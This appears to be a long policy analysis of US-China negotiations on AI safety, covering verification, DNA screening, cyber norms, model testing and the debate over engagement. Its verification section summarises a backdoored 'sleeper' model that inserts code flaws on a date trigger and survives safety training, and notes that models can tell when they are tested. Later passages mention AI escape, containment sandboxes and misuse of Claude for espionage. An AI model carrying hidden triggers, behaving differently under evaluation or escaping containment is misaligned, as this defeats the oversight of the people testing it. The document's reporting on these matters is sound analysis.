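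The American system is also unsettled. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put a new executive order into effect. The order asks developers to give agencies up to thirty days to test the most capable models before release, chiefly for cyber abilities. Companies can refuse, and the benchmark is classified because a public threshold could reveal what American agencies can do. That secrecy will make it harder for Bessent to exchange testing methods with China on cyber abilities, which worry both governments most.

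Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiates with Bessent, but Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the Cyberspace Administration. Asia Society warns that the negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most.

New American administrations also replace many senior officials, at least every eight years and often every four. Zhuang Rongwen has run China's Cyberspace Administration since 2018, through the first Trump administration, the Biden administration and into the second Trump administration. Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva channel mainly to its reliance on generalist diplomats and White House staff instead of technical institutions. Sullivan recalled that Trump's new team was not interested, which is a simpler explanation. Still, the US AI Safety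 Institute survived the same transition under a new name, CAISI, which supports Asia Society's view that technical bodies last longer than diplomatic arrangements.

To narrow the gap, each government could name a technical body for the other to deal with and give it direct access to the negotiators. One practical problem is that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an obvious candidate for China's body, is on an American trade blacklist. Asia Society expects a workable structure to take at least one or two years. It thinks the talks could push China to concentrate its testing in a few institutes, and suggests that nuclear and biological risks might be the easiest place to start.

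### What one country can check about the other

Verification matters when a country could gain by secretly breaking an agreement. If the United States and China both promised not to train models above a certain size, one that cheated might get a large military or commercial advantage. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, without revealing its own models.

Large data centers are the easiest thing to check because their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment show up in satellite photographs. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the power capacity of big American sites, based on such photographs and public permits. Analysts can make similar estimates for China, though with fewer documents. The estimates put an upper limit on how much computing a site can do, but they do not show what its chips are doing.

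Chip purchases leave records, but the records are incomplete. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes conditions that require an exporter to explain how the buyer screens customers and to list certain remote users. These records omit smuggled chips. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the case was still open in November 2026. American export records also omit the chips that China makes, and China has no comparable way to count the chips inside the United States.

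A training run is much harder to verify. In one method, the developer saves a digital fingerprint of the model at regular intervals. An inspector later picks a few intervals, repeats those parts of the training on a trusted computer and checks that the fingerprints match. This can show that the declared training produced the declared model, but it cannot rule out a secret run somewhere else. The inspector also has to handle the data and the model, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

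Mauricio Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that states could eventually use six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. However, many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat. Even if they worked, they would mainly cover facilities with thousands of advanced chips, and a company that distills a rival's model may need far fewer.

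Nobody can reliably prove that a model has not been copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could therefore inspect a company's servers, find the copy it knows about and still miss another on a drive in a safe.

It is also hard to find out what a model was trained to do. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behavior. An inspector who did not know the trigger could easily approve such a model. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that models were increasingly able to detect when they were being tested, which is a problem for ordinary testing as well.

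The two governments can avoid some of the problem of verification by starting with promises that are in each country's own interest to keep, since cheating would gain little. They could also pay for joint research on inspection equipment, as the scientists in Venice proposed. For now, the two sides would mostly have to trust each other to keep any agreement that depends on the contents of a model.

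### Private companies and models anyone can download

Private companies own the leading AI models, which limits what either government can promise. An American negotiator can describe what OpenAI or Google does voluntarily, but binding them would require a contract, a new regulation or an act of Congress. The Straits Times reported that Trump has dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation as a "hoax".

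The companies are still subject to government control. Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use soon after receiving the export control order in June 2026, and China can refuse to approve a generative AI service for public release. Both governments can act quickly when they see a threat to national security. In the United States, the gap in regulation is largely a political choice that another administration or Congress could reverse.

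Open-weight models are a more lasting problem. Once a developer releases the weights, users can remove the safeguards through further training. China could stop a company from releasing its next model, but neither government could recall one that thousands of people had downloaded. Earlier in 2026, the US Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that American companies keep behind safeguards could be available in an open model without safeguards in less than a year.

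Neither government currently wants to restrict open models. China's developers use open release to spread their technology at home and abroad, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure to restrict open releases as an attempt to hold China back. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value", and Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States needed more of them to counter China. Engineers from both countries could work on safeguards that are harder to remove, which MacCarthy and Schonander consider an unsolved problem suited to cooperation. Governments could also ask developers to test a model for a few specific dangers before releasing its weights, because no one can stop it from spreading afterwards.

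### What each side means by safety

Chinese rules on AI safety cover political content as well as accidents. A 2024 Chinese technical standard lists 31 risks that generative AI services must guard against, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting people to overturn the political system. In September 2025, the US government's CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that counted how often they repeated Chinese government narratives CAISI considered inaccurate. It therefore marked down some of the answers that Chinese regulators want. If the two governments agreed to recognize each other's safety tests without specifying which ones, they would soon disagree about whether a given model had passed.

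The two countries also define the subject differently. For China, a fair international system for AI includes help for developing countries and access to technology. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) found that they disagreed about both the role of the UN and the values that rules should reflect. Access also complicates technical discussions. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a system without using it, but officials in Washington may hear this as a request for sensitive technology, according to Asia Society.

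In another respect, the two official positions have grown closer since Geneva. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. American officials raised similar dangers in 2024, when the Chinese delegation called some of them academic. Meanwhile, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of its testing institute and aimed its June 2026 order mainly at cyber threats. China's framework now covers loss of control more clearly than the American order does, though this does not show how much priority Chinese leaders give the risk.

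The two governments may not need a shared definition to agree on particular tests. They could test whether a model helps an untrained person complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, for example, and leave each country to regulate political content as it likes. The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue still had two glossaries after years of work, so the models under discussion could be outdated before the two sides agree on a common vocabulary.

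### Which obstacles have stopped agreements

The public record gives more evidence for some obstacles than for others. In order of how clearly each one has stopped or prevented an agreement, they are:

1. **Competition.** In Geneva the Americans would not discuss the export controls, the Chinese kept raising them, and by the participants' account this crowded out the subject of the meeting. Trump himself gave American leadership as his reason for not wanting new guardrails. Still, the governments reached the Lima statement and the September 2026 agreement while the controls were in force, so competition has blocked limits on AI more than modest promises.

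2. **Changes of administration.** The Geneva channel ended when Biden left office, and official talks on AI did not resume until 2026. This is the clearest case of an obstacle ending an AI dialogue that already existed. It ranks below competition because the channel had produced no agreement of its own and had not met for eight months.

3. **Linkage.** China has openly suspended talks on military affairs, climate and nuclear arms over Taiwan. There is no proof that it did the same to the AI talks, although worsening relations may have delayed a second round in 2024.

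4. **Different meanings of safety.** The delegations in Geneva talked past each other about loss of control. Their disagreement probably made the meeting less useful, but the same governments later agreed on texts that left the important terms undefined.

5. **The expertise-authority gap.** It could slow the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects, and may already have done so, since neither government has announced the round of talks due in November. No published account blames the gap for a failed agreement.

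6. **Companies and open-weight models.** These limit what a government could deliver, and an incident channel will depend on companies reporting promptly. But neither government appears to have offered a limit on its companies and then found that it could not impose it.

7. **Verification.** No known US–China agreement on AI has failed because the parties could not check it, since they have never seriously negotiated one that needed checking. Its low place reflects how little they have attempted. If they tried to limit training or prohibit a dangerous ability, verification could quickly become the hardest problem after competition itself.

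## What could the two governments agree on next?

The United States and China are most likely to agree next on narrow measures that each would want to keep even if the other cheated, since neither can yet check how the other trains its models. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the best candidate. Comparing methods of testing models is another good one, and Bessent has said he expects it. Limits on AI that improves itself would address a greater danger, but the two governments are furthest from being able to agree on them. Specialists disagree about whether the talks should aim for exchanges of information, defined red lines or limits that bind both countries.

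### Four tests for a subject

A subject is a good candidate if:

1. both countries lose when something goes wrong, since neither will do much to prevent an accident that would hurt only its rival;
2. they can work on it without revealing much secret knowledge;
3. each can see whether the other complies, or would lose little if the other cheated;
4. each has an agency that can carry out the agreement.

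A Cold War case passes all four. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. An unauthorized Soviet explosion could have started a war that both countries would lose, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States did not need to check whether Soviet engineers used the idea, because it would be no worse off if they ignored it. The Soviet armed forces could install the devices by themselves.

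### Two studies of common ground

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already hold similar views. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. They read each document in its original language and labelled 430 passages, each by the risk or governance method it discussed. Two of them separately rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

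They found strong overlap on the risks of unreliable systems and of users knowing too little about the systems they use. Both countries also favored using AI to improve safety and consulting outside groups. Overlap was moderate on dangerous abilities, cybersecurity, model evaluation and model registration. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and controls on inputs such as computing power.

The strongest agreement was therefore on the least controversial subjects. The moderate ratings also hide some important differences. Both countries want developers to test models before release, but when a Chinese state think tank tested for hazardous chemicals, it put the topic in a category of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order on AI focused on whether a model made a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone. A model that refused to name a poison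 but corrected someone's laboratory technique might pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

The American half of the comparison is also out of date. Of its 189 passages, 161 came from nine executive branch documents, and Trump has revoked the most important of these, Biden's order. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and add that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable.

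Bucknall and colleagues used their own judgment to rate what a country might lose by working with a rival on four areas of safety research.

| Area of research | Could make AI more capable everywhere | Could help the rival catch up | Could expose other secrets | Could give the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
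| Shared protocols and good practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Model evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are rated safest because they mostly record what both sides already know, which also limits how much either can learn. Verification is more promising than its current difficulties suggest, because rivals can research how to check a claim without revealing anything about their own models. A partner could secretly build a way to fake compliance into the tools, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They did not estimate the benefits of work in any area, so a low risk rating alone is not a reason to choose an area. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both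 studies, so they are not fully independent of each other.

### Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups

A criminal or terrorist group can get help from a powerful model by stealing its weights, tricking a company's online service or downloading an open-weight model. Theft is the easiest of these for the two governments to discuss. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about it in both countries, for example in a Tencent report on preventing leaks of model information inside a company. Bucknall and colleagues suggest shared standards for protecting weights, with each company keeping its own defenses secret, much as countries have agreed on common cryptographic standards. A country that ignored the standards would mainly put its own companies at risk, so the other would have little need to check whether it was following them.

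A standard against model theft would be difficult to agree on because each government's intelligence services may want to steal the other country's models. Officials could safely compare how long a defense should hold against a skilled criminal gang, but they would not want to describe the defense's weak points. The standard would also do nothing about open-weight models, which neither government currently wants to restrict.

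### Biological misuse and DNA orders

Someone can learn a laboratory procedure from an AI model, but building a virus from scratch also requires its DNA, and laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies voluntarily compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. DNA companies ship abroad, so careless screening in either country endangers both.

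This subject does well on all four tests. The genomes of most known pathogens are already public, so the two governments could agree on much of the list without revealing secrets. Each has health and science agencies that could set rules for the companies. Compliance is also unusually easy to check, because an inspector can place an order without needing access to a company's premises. In an experiment reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. Screening was evidently poor, as 36 of them shipped the fragments.

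Screening cannot stop everyone, because some laboratories own machines that make short pieces of DNA. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere also reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed some of them. The two governments distrust each other over biological weapons and the origin of COVID-19, so they would probably find it easier to agree on screening commercial orders than on anything involving military laboratories.

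### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

Xiao proposes that the two governments identify protected types of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. The lists might include attacks on hospitals or on the safety systems of nuclear power stations. Both countries would be harmed if a criminal gang or an escaped AI agent attacked these targets, and each has an agency responsible for protecting networks.

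The two governments are less likely to agree on limits to their own cyber operations. In 2015 a UN expert group with American and Chinese members agreed that states should not deliberately damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Since 2023 American agencies have accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American power, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them during a war. China denies this and accuses the United States of hacking too. Another promise would be hard to check, and neither military wants to reveal its capabilities or give up the option of using them. A list limited to criminals and runaway agents therefore has better prospects, though the victim of an attack may not know at first whether a government was behind it.

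### Methods for testing models

Exchanging AI testing methods needs almost no verification. If one side described its methods badly or left some out, the other would learn less but be no more exposed than before. Secrecy is a problem mainly for tests on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and much less for tests of reliability.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could start with less sensitive questions, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would be a poor start for the US and China, because they disagree about which political statements are false. They could more easily compare how often a model invents a citation or writes code that does not work. Another possible topic is how to build "sandboxes", isolated computer environments, that really constrain a model under test. The Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan raised this question at a Brookings event, China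 Daily reported. Developers in both countries need an answer, and a better sandbox does not make the model inside it more capable.

CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could do this work, although neither can require companies to use the results.

### Autonomous weapons and encounters at sea or in the air

A general limit on autonomous weapons would be very hard to check, and the pledge Bessent described after Shenzhen does not define its main terms. Encounters between ships and aircraft are a narrower subject. In 2014 and 2015 the two defense ministries agreed on rules for safe distances and radio contact, which they could extend to drones. They could require a drone to identify itself and keep a set distance, and require a person to authorize any use of its weapons, as Colin Kahl has proposed.

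Other crews could see whether a drone kept its distance, but not who authorized a shot. Visibility also does not guarantee compliance. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, even though the rules for aircraft had been in place for eight years by then.

In 2016 Chinese sailors seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later. The incident was fairly easy to settle because the drone had no crew. But for the same reason, each side may be tempted to take more risks with the other's drones. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and that work could include rules for drones. In Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua is more cautious, and would first deepen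 existing agreements on military principles rather than rush into substantive military talks.

### AI that improves itself or escapes control

An AI system that escaped human control could be disastrous for both countries. Both acknowledged this danger by signing the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit in November 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the declaration's warning about "unintended issues of control". In the documents they studied from early 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about self-replication and evasion of oversight in China, but much more in the United States. Chinese interest has grown since. Sun, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University and the state-linked China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations all raised loss of control in essays published around the May 2026 summit, according to *China-US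 launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Preventing escape should be easier to negotiate than limiting self-improvement, because every developer wants to keep its models contained, whatever its rivals do. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, helped contain the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face, so defensive tools from one country can already be useful in the other. But a company that stops using AI to speed up its research may fall behind one that continues, and neither government could tell from outside whether the other's companies had stopped. No agency in either country now has the job of enforcing such a limit. For now, the two governments could compare containment methods and fund joint research on verification, which would be useful if they later wanted to limit self-improvement.

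### The candidates compared

The table separates the easier and harder parts of several subjects. The ratings are judgments about conditions in December 2026.

| Subject | Both lose? | Little secrecy needed? | Compliance visible or unimportant? | Agencies ready? | Possible first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of models by criminals or terrorists | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | A shared standard for protecting weights |
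| Screening of DNA orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | A common list and test orders |
| Cyberattacks by criminals or runaway agents | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | A list of protected systems |
| Cyberattacks by governments | Partly | No | No | Yes | Reaffirming the 2015 UN principle |
| Methods for testing models | Yes | Depends on the test | Yes | Partly | Reliability tests on open-weight models |
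| Drones at sea or in the air | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes, while military talks continue | Rules on distance and identification |
| Autonomous weapons in general | Partly | No | No | Yes | Shared definitions |
| Containment of AI that might escape | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | A comparison of sandboxes |
| Limits on AI that improves itself | Yes | No | No | No | Joint research on verification |

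### Comparing biological tests without sharing the dangerous parts

Suppose the two governments want to know whether new models could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Each would need to understand what the other's test results mean, but neither would want to hand over a list of the hardest steps with the correct answers. They could proceed in five stages.

1. They agree on what to measure. A useful measure is how much more often untrained volunteers succeed with the model than with the internet alone.

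2. They practice on something harmless. Volunteers in both countries could try to insert a gene that makes ordinary laboratory bacteria glow, a common classroom exercise. Everyone would use the same open-weight model, so neither country would have to give the other access to a private one. If the American volunteers did much better than the Chinese ones, the testers could look for the reason before anything secret was involved.

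3. Each government writes its own dangerous questions and keeps them.

4. They check the secret tests against each other. Each side runs its own questions on the same ten open-weight models and tells the other only how the models ranked. Similar rankings would suggest that the two tests measure similar things. Some of the models should be equally capable in general but differ in their knowledge of biology. Otherwise the rankings might match just because stronger models do better at everything.

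5. They exchange conclusions about new models in broad terms, such as "no more help than the internet" or "serious help", without scores for individual questions.

Much of what the testers would need to discuss is statistics, which reveals nothing about biology. Suppose 12 of 100 volunteers succeed with the internet and 20 of another 100 succeed with the model. The model seems to raise the success rate by 8 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 18 points. One government might call the model safe and the other dangerous on the same evidence. The testers would need more than 300 volunteers in each group to detect an 8-point effect reliably.

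Some useful knowledge would still leak. A tester has to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing this can also make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction and greatly improved results on many tasks. The two sides could say how many attempts they allowed the model and whether they had switched off its safeguards, but keep their best techniques to themselves. They would also have to keep the rankings confidential, since a terrorist could use them to choose which model to download.

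A more ambitious version would test a private model with the other country's secret questions. The model and the questions would both go into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues report early trials suggesting that this can protect test questions. But each government would have to trust the enclave's chips and software, which a rival might have made. The five stages don't require that trust and could begin much sooner.

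### Exchange, red lines or binding limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings at which specialists share how they test models and reduce risks. They reject a treaty or "even shared norms" as the aim, and would put off red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. They borrow Sheehan's idea of parallel action, in which each government adopts a precaution for its own reasons without demanding one in return.

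Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, wants a "crisis management mechanism" with defined red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, stolen models and use by non-state groups. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, goes further and wants agreements that constrain both countries, but China more than the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote both men, think each expects too much of the next phase.

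The biological test shows how these approaches would differ. Under parallel action, each government would explain its test and decide for itself what to do with a model that failed. With red lines, they would also agree on a result neither should tolerate and whom to call if a model reached it. A binding agreement might forbid companies in both countries from releasing such a model, and each government would then want proof that the other's companies had obeyed.

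The Chinese proposals combine parts of these approaches. Xiao wants a joint technical working group and emergency contacts, which resemble the exchange MacCarthy and Schonander favor, but her negative lists are closer to Triolo's red lines. She also suggests talks on protecting children and on jobs because she considers these the least politically sensitive subjects. Such talks would be easy to arrange, but American job losses do little direct harm to China, so neither country much needs the other's help. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and wants the two countries to find red lines they can both accept.

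Cai insists that exchanges of incident reports and testing methods be mutual. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone. The two countries could still act in parallel, exchanging information while each makes its own rules. But an American delegation that arrived with a finished list of good practices would probably get a poor reception.

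None of these scholars speaks for the Chinese government. Xiao concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda, and that this leaves the United States to propose much of it.

### What the evidence favors

The record so far suggests that the next agreements are likely to be modest. The Lima statement and the September 2026 texts required neither country to give up anything it was known to want. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" guardrails meant, and that he would not allow strong regulation of AI (BigGo Finance). James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it (China Daily).

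Exchange has a weak record, since the Geneva talks of 2024 led to no second round, though better-chosen specialists might well do better. Parallel action suits work on sandboxes and protection against theft, but it would not persuade a company to slow its research while a rival continued.

Triolo's proposal now looks more achievable than its critics thought. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that his mechanism went beyond what the next phase could reasonably achieve, though they allowed for a commitment to make contact in urgent cases. In September, the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. That agreement supports the crisis part of his proposal more than the red lines, since neither government's text defines a red line.

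The best evidence for McGuire's view is a 2015 agreement on cyber theft. That September, as Washington prepared sanctions, Xi and Obama promised that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for its own companies. The security company FireEye later reported far fewer Chinese break-ins, but the decline had begun in 2014, and by 2018 American officials said China had broken the promise. Pressure can therefore produce a promise, and perhaps some restraint. Victims could detect many of those thefts on their own networks, but a secret training run leaves nothing for the other country to find.

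The form of agreement could vary by subject. Exchanging information is enough for testing methods and containment, because each side benefits from what it learns whatever the other does. For drones and incidents, the two governments need to agree on rules beforehand, because a commander or duty officer has no time to negotiate during an emergency. Limits on self-improving AI would have to bind both sides, so they would have to wait for better verification.

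Even the modest version has barely begun. In October, Sheehan and the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan hoped that the November round would turn the talks into a regular dialogue and provide some way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible, China Daily reported. Neither government has announced holding that round.

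## Is it prudent or naive to engage China on AI safety?

Whether it is prudent to engage China on AI safety depends on the kind of engagement. The United States has so far given up little by talking to China about AI dangers, and many American critics accept such talks, but they object to limits that American companies would obey and Chinese companies might not. Exchanging safety methods could prevent accidents in both countries but might also help a rival build better models. Chinese critics doubt that the United States is acting in good faith.

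### The case for engagement

Supporters point first to disasters that would hurt both countries, whoever caused them. Sullivan's examples include terrorists using AI to design a treatment-resistant biological weapon, automated trading that crashes the markets, and a powerful system pursuing aims its developers never intended. If someone designed a virus with a Chinese model, better American models might help find a treatment, but they would not keep the virus out of the United States. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, saying that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do".

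*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) draws on a Cold War precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to guard its nuclear weapons well, because terrorists could have stolen a bomb from one country and used it against the other. So the two governments described their safeguards to each other. Kissinger and Allison wanted Biden and Xi to start in a similar way, which would not have required either to give anything up. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks of AI, what his country was doing about them, and how he kept its companies from exporting dangers.

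Another argument is that a government may mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao warns that if the two governments distrust each other, the one harmed may retaliate before it learns what happened.

Supporters also think the United States gives up little by talking. Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while working hard to keep the competition from turning into conflict. In a Carnegie Endowment study, Chivvis and Hsia write that Biden's White House used dialogue to reduce misperception and did not treat it as a concession. They credit the dialogue with better crisis management and renewed Chinese help against fentanyl. Their main sources were the officials who ran the policy, but the Trump administration's record supports the same conclusion. It tightened chip controls again in November, so holding talks did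 not stop it from competing.

Even disappointing talks can provide information, as the Geneva meeting did. According to Sullivan, Russia had opposed wording like the Lima statement's in international bodies, so by agreeing to the statement, China also showed it would depart from Russia's position. Roytburg reported that Bengio described the goal to the UN Security Council as AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Chinese developers can hardly demonstrate this to Americans without some contact.

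### The case against

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that China wants an agreement on AI because it "intends to cheat". Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They expect that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They also think slowing everyone down would help China catch up. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and talent, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

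They add that arms control can leave the honest side ignorant. A country that stops working on a weapon also stops learning how it behaves, while a rival that secretly continues the work keeps learning.

Critics have recent evidence for their distrust. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. The group went after about thirty targets and got into roughly four. Less than four months before the report, China's premier had presented a global plan for governing AI. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported that witnesses before the House committee on China described decades of technology theft. These critics expect a Chinese delegation to use the talks to look responsible, learn what worries American testers,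 and ask for chips.

There is no public evidence that China has won any relief from chip controls through the AI talks. But Trump has suggested that the commerce secretary delayed new restrictions for the sake of good relations. If so, talks can lead the United States to make concessions that no agreement mentions.

The claim that China wants to slow its rival is harder to support. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman joined Amodei in calling for a joint slowdown and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). A government hoping to trap the United States in a pause should have welcomed these calls, but China's Foreign Ministry criticized the American debate. Beijing may have expected the terms of such a deal to favor the Americans, but its response does not fit Dodge and Hochberg's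 account well.

Skeptics also disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg fear that it would sign an agreement and cheat, whereas John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, worried that it would refuse to sign. In a television interview about nuclear weapons, published in Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), he supported Trump's meetings with foreign leaders but did not expect any agreements, because China "has resisted being part of any agreements".

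### Why Chinese critics doubt the Americans

Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported that Chinese experts saw little difference between Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse to stop, because they believed both wanted to hold China back. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet that gains from such a story, but the suspicion has some basis in an American policy that slowed only China. When Biden restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council saw the restrictions partly as arms control, according to The Japan Times (2023). They hoped that China's military would develop AI weapons more slowly without the chips, which would give governments time to agree on rules.

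The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply to Kissinger and Allison, called it unlikely that Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while also trying to stop AI from spreading to China. Xiao asked governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington announced its next chip rule less than three months later, just before the Shenzhen summit.

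Chinese officials also have reason to wonder whether an American promise would last. In 2018 Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The Geneva channel on AI did not continue after the presidency changed hands. A Chinese official could therefore apply Dodge and Hochberg's argument to the United States and ask why China should accept a limit that the next administration may drop.

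### Talking, sharing and accepting limits

Much of the argument mixes up three activities. The table shows what a country would risk in each if the other side acted in bad faith.

| Activity | Example | Main risk | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Explaining an accident to the other government | False reassurance, or restrictions delayed to protect the talks | Keep defenses and chip policy separate from the talks |
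| Sharing safety methods | Comparing tests for models that evade control | Helping the rival build more capable models or weapons | Share how to look for a danger, not what the tests found |
| Accepting limits | Pausing the training of larger models | Falling behind a rival that secretly continues | Require checks that work without trust |

Many skeptics oppose limits on AI but do not oppose all talks with China. Trump approved the incident channel, but ten days before the Washington summit he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Bessent warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences in the same speech that set out the dialogue's aims, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. McGuire wants both tighter chip controls and talks on safety, as MacCarthy and Schonander note. Dodge and Hochberg criticize treaties and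 international frameworks but do not discuss a line for reporting accidents.

Some supporters of engagement are also skeptical of limits on AI. Kissinger and Allison rejected proposals for a pause, arguing that no great power had ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use against it. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want a treaty. Amodei favors slowing down but has warned that Chinese companies could pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In the same report, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action was very difficult because they valued AI for global competition.

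Other Americans do want limits. Before the September summit, seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Their letter called for a formal agreement, which goes well beyond the dialogue the presidents announced. Someone could reject a pause as unenforceable and still support the incident channel.

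### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The promise Obama and Xi made in September 2015 covered only the theft of business secrets for commercial advantage, not spying for national security. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, the promise followed US pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and by the summer of 2015 it was preparing sanctions that would have spoiled Xi's first summit in Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

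The best public counts come from the security company FireEye, whose *Redline Drawn* (2016) covered 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. FireEye found 262 intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. Lawfare read the company's monthly chart as showing 60 to 70 active intrusions a month in 2014 and fewer than ten from autumn 2015. The monthly figures add up to more than 262 because an intrusion that lasted six months would count in each of them. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 percent fall in two years.

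The promise cannot explain most of the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganization of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. It suspected that a further drop just before the summit was meant to avoid embarrassment. The hacking also continued afterward, with thirteen of the groups breaking into company networks in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye could count only what it detected, and Segal and Laskai note that some hackers may have become harder to trace.

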